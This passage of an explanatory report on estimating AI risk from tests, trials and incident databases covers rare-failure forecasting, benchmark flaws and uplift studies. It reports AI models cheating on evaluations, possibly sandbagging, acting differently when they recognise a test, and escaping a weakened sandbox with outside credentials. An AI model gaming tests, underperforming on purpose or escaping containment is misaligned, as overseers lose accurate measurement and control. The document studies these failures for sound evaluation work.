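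After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million requests. To show that a failure happens less than once in a million requests, a developer would need about 3 million trials without a failure. The trials also have to be independent. If the 300 trials are 30 rewordings of each of ten requests, and the system treats all rewordings alike, they count as only ten trials, and the failure rate could still be 26%.

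Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information out of each trial by measuring the probability that a request produces a harmful answer, rather than only recording whether it did. They can estimate this probability by sampling many answers to the same request or, with less computation, by reading off the probabilities that the AI system assigns to the words of one particular harmful answer. If the system refuses a request 9,999 times out of 10,000, this method records a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, where an ordinary test would record a clean result.

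Jones and colleagues then take the ten most dangerous requests in the test set, convert each request's probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of how rare such requests are. Extending the line gives a forecast for larger numbers of requests.

Suppose that in a test set of 1,000 requests, the tenth most dangerous has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of producing the harmful answer and the most dangerous has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, for a request that is ten times rarer. The straight line implies that it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in requests. Among 10,000 requests, the most dangerous one should have an exponent of about 2.7, or a chance of 1 in 460. Among 100,000, it should have an exponent of about 1.8, or a chance of 1 in 60, which is far higher than that of any request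 in the test set.

Jones and colleagues tested whether a small sample of requests could forecast the result for a large one, using Anthropic's Claude models and requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI system wrote up to 100,000 requests for each substance. When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the most dangerous of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the actual value. By comparison, 900 trials without a failure would show only that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 300.

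Across all sample sizes in this experiment, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell-shaped distribution of scores. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high when a developer is deciding whether to release a system. Most of these forecasts concerned the exact wording of one harmful answer. In a smaller trial that sampled real answers and checked them for a telltale word, the average error was only a factor of 1.5.

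The largest extrapolation covered a thousandfold increase in requests, while popular AI services handle billions of requests a day. Jones and colleagues also drew the small and large samples from the same source, so they did not test the effect of a change in the kind of request. Real attackers learn which requests work and send more of them, which would tend to make the forecasts too low.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a later method for the same problem. The method splits a very unlikely event into a series of more likely stages. For example, a one-in-a-million failure can be split into six stages that each have a one-in-ten chance, and an analyst can estimate each chance from a modest number of trials. The paper also proposes a way to score these estimates that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

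Before release, OpenAI runs a simulation that replays realistic use. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), the simulation cannot precisely measure how often sufficiently rare events occur, so it is not enough on its own.

### Under-elicitation

Running more trials reduces random error, but not errors that push every trial the same way. Under-elicitation, for example, always makes a score too low. A tester may allow too little time, supply poor tools, or give the AI system a single attempt when a criminal could make many. If a system solves a task in 20% of attempts, a single attempt will usually fail, but someone who can try ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

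Safeguards have a similar effect on scores, which has been measured in one case. In September 2026, Anthropic released the same AI system under two names: Claude Fable 5.1, which blocks many requests about hacking and biology, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted users. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports, from a footnote by Anthropic, that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. The tasks that Fable lost were unrelated to cyber attacks. The gap would presumably be wider on real hacking tasks, which the safeguards are meant to block.

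On a 40-task test, 5.1 points would be two tasks. The SaferAI cyber models assume no safeguards, so a score from the public version would make their estimates too low. That score would be right for a scenario in which criminals have only the public version.

### Deliberate underperformance and test recognition

An AI system could also score low on purpose, for instance because a high score would lead its developer to restrict it. This error too can only lower a measured ability, but its size has not been established, since testers would have to know what the system would have scored if it had tried. When GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's biology tests, the commentator thezvi worried about deliberate underperformance in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Random error could also explain the lower scores, and the system did slightly better than its predecessor on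 harder biology tests.

More data exists on how often AI systems recognise that they are in a test. Anthropic lets an investigator examine a system's internal state during simulated situations, and a judge then rates how far awareness of the test influenced what the system did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier Claude models. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026).

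These percentages show how often recognition matters, but, as cheema objects, Anthropic gives neither the direction nor the size of its effect on behaviour. A system that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. A system could also look less safe than it is if, believing the scenario is fake, it takes a harmful step that it would refuse to take in a real one.

Anthropic also tested its AI systems in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, using more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.1 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 21% of the scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. In the simulated situations, Mythos 5.1 recognised the test 35% of the time and Mythos 5.2 did so 43% of the time. If the systems recognise the sandbox scenarios equally often, and never use outside files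 or credentials when they recognise a test, the rate for Mythos 5.2 without any recognition would be roughly 3.1 / 0.57, or 5.4%.

On these assumptions, recognition explains little of the improvement. Out of every 100 scenarios, Mythos 5.1 would have taken 65 to be real and broken out in 21 of those. Mythos 5.2 would have taken 57 to be real, and at the same rate it would have broken out in 18 of them, far more than the 3 that Anthropic observed. Either the newer system breaks out less often, or it recognised the sandbox much more often than the other situations. Only a direct measurement in the sandbox could show which explanation is right.

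Such errors matter most in models of loss of control, where tests of an AI system's behaviour are among the few inputs available. For misuse scenarios, the analyst mainly needs to know what the system can do when a person directs it.

### Contamination and faulty tasks

If a system was trained on the test tasks or their solutions, it can answer from memory, and its score will be too high. Researchers call this contamination. It is hard to avoid when a test draws on public material. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 tasks from open-source software projects, and the original programmers' fixes are online.

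OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a check for contamination in which one AI system questioned three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. All three could reproduce the original repair or specific details of the task description for at least some tasks. OpenAI had first suspected contamination when its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 only because of its training data, contamination added 6.2 points to its score. The true effect could be larger, because remembering training data may also have helped it with tasks that looked solvable.

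The 31 tasks were almost impossible to solve because of faults in the test. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In most of these cases, the automatic grader required details that the task description did not mention, so it rejected correct solutions.

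The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that o3 found difficult. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole test. A capable system without inside knowledge could therefore score at most about 84%, if the other tasks are sound. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left very little room to show further progress. Faulty tasks of this kind make scores too low, and the error is larger for more capable systems, because a weak system would have failed many of the same tasks anyway.

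OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. An AI-assisted review flagged 27.4% of the tasks, and human engineers flagged 34.1%. Some graders were again too strict. Others checked too little and accepted incomplete work, which makes scores too high. Human reviewers considered insufficient checking the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review.

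The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a system that passed all the sound tasks and none of the broken ones would score 70%, so the system that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Lenient graders, lucky guesses and contamination could all have contributed, but readers cannot tell from the score alone how much each did.

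Both audits concern general programming rather than hacking, but cyber benchmarks share some of the same weaknesses because many of them also use public material and automatic graders. Cybench's puzzles, for example, come from past hacking competitions, and participants have published solutions to many of them online.

### Cheating

An AI system cheats when it completes a task in a way that the task's rules or scope exclude. If the tester does not notice, the score will be too high. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) monitored its own cyber tests for cheating. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every AI system in the analysis attempted to cheat some of the time. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the automated monitor may have missed cases. Asking the systems did not solve the problem, since they described their own cheating as wrong less than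 half the time.

Many attempts to cheat on a test fail, and only successful ones inflate the score. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its test records in late 2025 and found few successes, though attempts were much more common on most of the tests. On Cybench, CAISI identified three cases in which GPT-5 had submitted an answer from the internet, which would add at most 7.5 points to its score. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini had passed five of 498 tasks with changes that satisfied the grader without properly fixing the software, which adds one point.

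In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes 25 scenarios for measuring how often AI agents cheat. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was at 4.1%.

If a system cheated at the same rate in a test of ability, and every attempt succeeded and went unnoticed, its score could be too high by up to that rate. That would be about 4 points for Fable 5.2, while cheating could account for most of Gemini 3.8 Flash's score. The rates may well differ in other tests, because some tasks offer more opportunities to cheat than others.

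Low cheating rates also matter when a system is in use. Gray Swan argues, in a report quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, that agents encounter chances to cheat many times a day. A system that cheats at a rate of 0.8% would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent opportunities.

Once testers have detected cheating, they must decide how to count it. The research organisation METR estimates a "time horizon" for each AI system, which is how long people need for tasks that the system completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day. The system cheated so often that the result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating, as the figures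 from METR (2026) show.

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, leaving out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of at least 24, far more than any random error in the earlier examples. Counting cheating as failure can make the result too low, because the system might have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success can make the result too high. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes most of the evidence about long tasks, which explains the very wide range in the second row.

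Cheating in tests has also changed a developer's view of the risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low" instead of "very low". Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how AI models behaved in cyber tests.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out. For example, a system might pass 22 of 40 tasks, or 55%, but have looked up the answers to two of them, while four of the tasks it failed have faulty graders that no solution can pass. Counting the two looked-up answers as failures and excluding the four faulty tasks gives 20 out of 36, or 56%, which is close to the original score. Correcting only the cheating would give 50%, and correcting only for the faulty tasks would give 61%. Correcting only the error that is easiest to find can therefore make an estimate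 worse.

### Saturation

A test is saturated when the best AI systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. A full score gives only a lower bound on ability. If a system solves all 40 tasks in a test, Wilson's formula gives a lower bound of 91% for its success rate on similar tasks, but the result doesn't measure its ability on harder ones. Two systems with full scores may therefore differ greatly in how much they could help an attacker.

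The SaferAI cyber models would give the same estimate for every system that solves all the tasks in both benchmarks, however much damage it could help to cause. Faulty tasks can make the estimates level off sooner, because scores stop rising well below 100%, as they did on SWE-bench Verified. An analyst who mistakes that plateau for a limit of the AI systems will underestimate them.

Cybench and BountyBench probably no longer separate the leading systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved about half of Cybench by October 2025, and scores on SWE-Bench Pro show how quickly systems can solve the remaining tasks in a test. In the summary of its September 2026 system card, Anthropic names four cyber tests on which Mythos 5.1 clearly outperforms Claude Opus 5: ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench is among them. Without current scores on both benchmarks,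 an analyst cannot update the SaferAI cyber models, and switching to another test would require new expert estimates for its tasks.

Large tests can stay informative for longer. Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark tests whether AI systems can find 1,829 published software flaws. Help Net Security reports scores of 89.6% for Mythos 5.2 and 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic tested with its safeguards disabled. If the flaws are independent of one another, the 8.3-point difference has a margin of error of only about 2.3 points. On a 40-task test, the margin would be about 15 points, and the same difference could easily be due to chance.

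When scores are near the maximum, comparing failures is more informative than comparing successes. Mythos 5.2 found only a tenth more flaws than Opus 5.5 but missed 44% fewer. All the flaws were public, so exposure to them in training could have raised both scores, and the newer system had perhaps seen more of them.

For risks other than cyber attacks, developers may have no such replacement. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator thezvi complained in 2026 that Anthropic's tests of how well its systems work autonomously were "fully saturated" and that the company was relying on impressions instead. Anthropic's September system card rates the risk from automated AI research as low on the grounds that Mythos 5.1 is still well below the ability of the company's researchers and engineers, a comparison that a saturated test cannot quantify.

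## From test performance to effects in the world

Even if a hacking test had no random error, faulty tasks or cheating, an AI system's score of 55% would only show how well it does on tasks of that kind. The ransomware calculation requires the chance that a gang using the system breaks into a company whose staff are trying to stop the attack.

Test designers want repeatable results, so they give every AI system the same tasks, files and grader. A competition puzzle always has a solution, a failed attempt has no consequences, and nobody changes the puzzle while the system works on it. A real attack is harder in several ways. A company's network may have no flaw that criminals can use, and a clumsy attempt may alert the defenders. The criminals also have to notice when the AI system is wrong and complete every step of the attack. But they can pick the worst-defended of thousands of companies,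 while a system taking a test cannot swap a hard puzzle for an easy one.

### Construct validity and external validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence about the ability the test is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators and uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Language models struggle with large numbers, so a high AIME score does not predict how well a model handles the same kind of problem when the numbers are large.

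Cyber tests raise the same difficulty. In one Cybench puzzle, the solver must get a forbidden command past a filter in a Python program. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses this puzzle as one of five indicators of whether a criminal group could develop and deploy malware inside a large company. The two tasks share some skills, but the puzzle does not involve staying hidden on someone else's machines.

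Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading research conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The designers of 27% took at least some tasks from whatever data was easy to obtain. The review excludes tests that AI companies build for themselves and never submit to a conference, so the figures for tests of dangerous abilities could be better or worse.

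External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other people, places and times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same. The benchmarks may have measured knowledge quite well, though their results did not carry over to conversations with users.

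The report calls the whole problem the "evaluation gap". Benchmark results alone "cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk", according to a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026). The report also says that testers cannot foresee every way a system might fail. For example, users have got past safeguards by putting a harmful request in the past tense. A risk model would omit the scenario for an unforeseen failure of this kind, rather than assign it a wrong number.

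### Four kinds of assessment

Analysts can narrow the gap by using assessments that resemble the risk factor more closely, but these cost more.

| Assessment | What testers observe | What the analyst must still assume | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Correct answers | That people can turn the answers into successful action | Lowest |
| Isolated task, such as a hacking puzzle | One finished piece of work | That the skill works on a defended target and combines with the other steps | Low |
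| Simulated network | A chain of steps against realistic machines | That real networks and defenders resemble the simulation | Higher |
| Randomised uplift study | People's success with and without AI | That attackers resemble the participants, and the crime resembles the study's tasks | Highest |

In a randomised uplift study, researchers choose at random which participants get AI help. The two groups then differ only by luck and by the help itself, so a large difference in success is good evidence that AI caused it.

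The order in the table applies to attacks by people who use AI as an assistant. For attacks that an AI system carries out alone, a test on a simulated network measures something closer to the risk factor than a study of human participants does. None of the four shows how many people want to attack or how much damage a successful attack would cause.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The largest published trial of this kind in biology comes from Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Participants came to the laboratory for up to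 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, about 23,000 hours in total.

They worked on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a model virus rather than a dangerous one. Staff gave them goals but no instructions. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The AI systems ran without the safety filters that normally block requests about dangerous biology.

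Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% range from 0.24 to 2.62. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

Novices gain far more from AI when they only have to write answers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices took short-answer and coding tests in biology, some with AI and some with only the internet. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On a test of practical virology knowledge, average scores rose from 5.1% to 27.7%.

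The rise in these scores probably overstates how much AI helps untrained people succeed in the laboratory. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) name tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice, as one reason uplift in biology is hard to measure. In the Active Site trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI system. The AI systems often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and Hong and colleagues think novices may lack the knowledge to notice such mistakes.

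The trial could also understate what practised users would achieve. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the system. But participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped.

### What a null result rules out

In a null result, the groups differ by no more than chance could explain. AI may still have an effect, and the effects that the result rules out depend partly on whether the analyst measures uplift as a difference or as a ratio.

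Before the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. A standard formula applied to the actual counts gives a 95% range for the difference of about −10 to +7 percentage points, so the trial is strong evidence against the assumed gain of 21.6 points. But the assumed rates also imply that AI roughly doubles the success rate, and a doubling lies well within the range of 0.24 to 2.62. The tasks were so hard for both groups that a doubling would have added only five successes.

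A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to 12.3%, the trial's power would have been only about 36%.

Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimate that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. They had not planned this analysis in advance, which weakens it somewhat. People with AI also had a higher completion rate than those without it at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. The evidence favours a modest benefit and makes an average gain above 2.6-fold unlikely.

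Modest benefits at each step of an attack still matter because the probabilities of the steps multiply. In the ransomware example, AI raised the chance of success at each of the three steps by only 10 percentage points, but the chance of a successful attack rose from 4% to 9%. A trial with 75 people in each group would detect each change less than a third of the time. If researchers ran a separate trial of this size for each step, all three would give null results about 40% of the time, even though AI had more than doubled the attackers' success rate.

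Larger trials would help, but the number of participants needed grows quickly as the effect gets smaller. In the pilot by Murray and colleagues, cyber experts judged that the AI systems of the time raised a criminal group's chance of developing and deploying malware from 25% to between 30% and 35%. A trial would need about 570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 32.5%, the middle of that range. That is more than seven times as many participants as Active Site's trial had.

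A null result also applies only to the conditions of the study. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and tested AI systems from mid-2025, which developers have since replaced with stronger ones. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

### From a trial result to a yearly risk

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, shows how much has to be added to a trial result to obtain a risk. Righetti wrote this analysis for the research organisation GovAI and is also a senior author of the paper on the Active Site trial. The scenario is an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths, started by one person or a group of up to five. Righetti multiplies five factors to get its yearly probability:

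people × chance of laboratory success × chance of operational success × share who try each year × chance that an epidemic follows

Operational success means overcoming obstacles outside the laboratory, such as avoiding detection. Righetti calculates the first four factors separately for biologists with a laboratory doctorate, for people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and for everyone else. For the science graduates, the baseline is roughly

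20 million × 0.01 × 0.26 × 0.03 per million × 0.2 ≈ 0.03% a year

Only about 150,000 biologists have the right doctorate, but Righetti assumes they are 20 times as likely to succeed in the laboratory and ten times as likely to try. They account for about three quarters of the baseline. Righetti's Monte Carlo simulation gives a total of 0.15% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%.

Righetti then supposes that AI systems can produce satisfactory attack plans and that, in a trial, AI help enables an additional 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus in a laboratory. The yearly risk rises to 1.05%, with a range from 0.15% to 12.75%. Multiplying Righetti's central values, without a simulation, shows where the increase comes from.

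| Change, each added to those above | Basis | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | 0.16% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | Supposed trial result | 0.47% |
| Other people's laboratory success rises from 0.1% to 1% | Judgement | 0.57% |
| Biologists' laboratory success rises from 20% to 40% | Judgement | 0.69% |
| Graduates and other people become twice as likely to try | Judgement | 1.14% |

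The assumed trial result on its own raises the risk about threefold, and Righetti's further judgements more than double it again. The attack plans do not change the figures, because Righetti assumes that their benefit is roughly offset by the lower average ability of the additional people who succeed in the laboratory, compared with those who can already do so without AI.

These judgements affect the practical conclusion. Righetti values the 12,000 additional expected deaths a year at about $100 billion, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. With the trial result alone, the increase would be valued at only about $34 billion. But leaving out the other changes would also be a judgement, because it would assume that AI helps only graduates, when a system that helped them this much would presumably help other people too.

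The evidence for the factors that do not change also varies in quality. Righetti rates it as high for the number of people, which comes from degree and wealth statistics, and for the number of deaths once an epidemic has begun, which comes from past pandemics. Righetti rates it as low for laboratory success, the share of people who try, and the chance that an epidemic follows. The share who try is the hardest estimate to improve, because no laboratory trial can narrow its range. Righetti derived it from a handful of past plots and from comparisons with other rare crimes, such as attempts to assassinate US presidents, and it ranges from a tenth of the central value to ten times that value.

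Six experts and five highly rated forecasters reviewed the analysis and gave their own estimates. Their medians were 0.1% for the baseline and 0.6% with AI, which are close to Righetti's figures, but the estimates were not independent because the reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning first.

The Active Site trial's real result can replace the supposed one, and the risk estimate again depends on whether the effect is expressed as a ratio or a difference. The top of the 95% range for the ratio, 2.62, would raise the graduates' laboratory success from 1% to 2.6% and the total risk to about 0.21% a year. The top of the range for the difference, 7 percentage points, would raise their success to 8% and the total risk to about 0.38% a year. The estimates differ because 6.6% of the trial's internet group succeeded, far more than the 1% that Righetti assumes for graduates.

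That discrepancy may arise because the trial's tasks were easier than making influenza, or because Righetti's estimate is too low. Differences in persistence may also contribute. Active Site paid its participants, who attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average, whereas Righetti estimates that only about a third of would-be attackers who put in a month of work would continue for three months. But attackers who do persist could work for much longer than the trial's eight weeks. In a survey that Righetti used, the typical answers implied that 85% of the graduates' successes without AI would come from people who had worked for at least six months. The trial was too short to show whether AI would help those people, or whether it would help others succeed before they gave up.

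### A jump in one ability

A large gain in ability may have an unclear practical effect. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed Anthropic's AI system Claude Mythos Preview and found a real jump in its ability to exploit software flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

Finding a flaw means discovering a weakness in a program, and exploiting it means writing code that uses the weakness to break in. Criminals who attack companies through published flaws that the companies have not yet repaired only need to exploit them, so the jump in exploitation ability could matter immediately. Criminals who need a flaw that nobody else knows about must find it first, so the unclear evidence about finding flaws matters more in their case.

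How much better exploitation of software flaws raises the risk also depends on what other methods the attacker can use. In the earlier example of a criminal who could try both routes, phishing worked 30% of the time and an unrepaired flaw 40% of the time, for a combined chance of 58%. If better exploitation raised the second figure to 60%, the combined chance would be 72%. A 50% increase in success through software flaws would therefore increase break-ins by only about a quarter. It would not affect the success rate of a gang that relies entirely on phishing.

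### Using a weak indicator

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that tests of AI systems' cyber abilities miss real-world risk. Evidence from biology supports this concern, since AI helped novices much more with written answers than with laboratory work. Murray and colleagues concede much of the point, noting that no cyber benchmark links particular scores to particular threats.

They reply that an analyst can model the link between test performance and real-world effects instead of ignoring it. An imperfect indicator is still useful if dangerous systems score high more often than harmless ones, and the analyst accounts for how much more often they do.

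In the ransomware example, suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI system doubles the chance of the third step, locking the files, from 0.2 to 0.4. Otherwise it has no effect. The expected damage is then $12 million a year, compared with a baseline of $10 million. Now suppose that the system passes a test that 80% of helpful systems pass, but that 40% of unhelpful ones pass too. The probability that the system is helpful rises from 20% to

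(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 33%

and the expected damage rises to $13.3 million. An analyst who took the pass as proof would report $20 million, and one who dismissed the test would stay at $12 million. If helpful and unhelpful systems passed equally often, the second analyst would be right.

This reply is weak because the 80% and the 40% are invented. To estimate such figures, researchers need cases in which they have measured both test performance and its practical effect. The two biology studies provide a first, rough comparison. In one, AI help made correct written answers about 3.4 times as common. In the other, it made success on a typical laboratory task about 1.4 times as likely. On a logarithmic scale, less than a third of the gain carried over. But the studies differed in their tasks and participants, and the laboratory trial's uncertainty range is compatible with anything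 from no carry-over to about four fifths. For a cyber benchmark, an analyst would need a similar comparison, using a study of people attacking realistic networks.

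## Incident records as data on frequency and severity

Analysts rely on records of past incidents to estimate risk factors that benchmarks and trials don't measure, such as how many attacks criminals attempt in a year and how much their victims lose. To get a rate, they divide the number of harmful events by the number of occasions on which harm could have happened, such as conversations with a chatbot or attempts to break into a company. Both numbers are usually unreliable because many harmful events go unrecorded, few companies publish how often people use their AI systems, and nobody has a full count of failed attacks.

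Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that a raw count of incidents therefore mixes three quantities:

recorded incidents = uses × harm per use × share of harms recorded

Suppose that an AI system harms someone once in every 10,000 uses, and that this never changes.

| Year | Uses | Harmful events | Share recorded | Recorded incidents |
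|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| 2 | 10 million | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| 3 | 20 million | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |

In the second year, the share of incidents recorded doubles because journalists take more interest. An analyst who divides recorded incidents by uses would see the rate rise from 5 to 10 per million and conclude that the system had become twice as dangerous, although the true rate is 100 per million throughout. By the third year the count has quadrupled, with increased reporting and wider use contributing equally.

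Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an event must pass to appear in a public database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI contributed, and make a record. The record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. If 70% of events pass each stage, only about 12% appear in the database. Some events are also more likely to be included than others. A fatal crash of a driverless car in the United States will probably appear, but a credit-scoring system that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country probably will not.

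Driverless cars are among the few AI systems with usable figures for both the number of incidents and the amount of use. US regulators, who require companies to report certain crashes, recorded 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles over the same period, so the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 crashes per million miles even though the count nearly doubled.

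The figure of 187 million miles is uncertain because it is scaled up from the mileage of Waymo, the largest operator, using the average of two figures for its market share, 49% and 68%. The 68% is Waymo's share of crash reports, so using it for mileage assumes that Waymo's cars crash as often per mile as other operators' cars. Using only the 49% share would give a rate of about 4.4 crashes per million miles, and using only the 68% share would give about 7.5, both below the 2024 rate.

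### Three public databases

Volunteers submit reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and human editors check them. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to sort clusters of articles from a news platform. The MIT AI Incident Tracker collects no incidents of its own. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, it uses language models to classify the incidents in the AIID, so a trend that appears in both comes from only one source.

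| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MIT AI Incident Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Submissions, mostly news articles | Clusters of news articles | AI Incident Database |
| What counts | Alleged harm or near-harm that implicates an AI system | Events in which AI led to harm; hazards, which could plausibly do so, are listed separately | Whatever the AI Incident Database accepts |
| Who decides | Human editors | Language models | Language models classify, but do not select |
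| Severity | Described in the reports | Type of harm, such as death or injury | Score from 1 to 5 for each of ten types of harm |
| Size in 2026 | 1,460 incidents around mid-year | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards around mid-year | 1,600 incidents |

The OECD monitor is larger partly because it can count one event several times. It processes news in four-day windows, so an article that appears a week after the others may become a separate incident. It also includes articles about general patterns. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for US cases from 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles. The much smaller AIID had 12 matching entries, six of which concerned individual cases.

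In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged both databases with a third, the AIAAIC Repository. They removed OECD entries in which no harm occurred or AI played no part, and were left with 9,001 distinct incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. Even a screened list combines very different technologies, and Simon Mylius, who helped to build the MIT tracker, told TIME that this mixture makes trends in the AIID very difficult to see.

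A risk model also needs the size of each harm, and the coding of severity is weak. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* rates severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two experts independently rated the same ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Several language models agreed with the experts' final joint ratings at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, but that is a low standard, and ten incidents is a very small sample.

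Coders agree more on the type of harm than on its severity. When Allmendinger and colleagues had two language models code the type of risk, the models' agreement was between 0.88 and 0.90. Both models came from Anthropic, so they may share some mistakes, though the main one also agreed closely with a human coder on 100 incidents. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, coders reached acceptable agreement on the category of harm but only moderate agreement on how the AI system had failed. An analyst can therefore trust a count of incidents by type more than an average severity score. Severity scores also don't correspond to fixed amounts in dollars or deaths, so a score of 4 does not mean twice the damage of a score of 2.

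### Unreported cases and unclear causes

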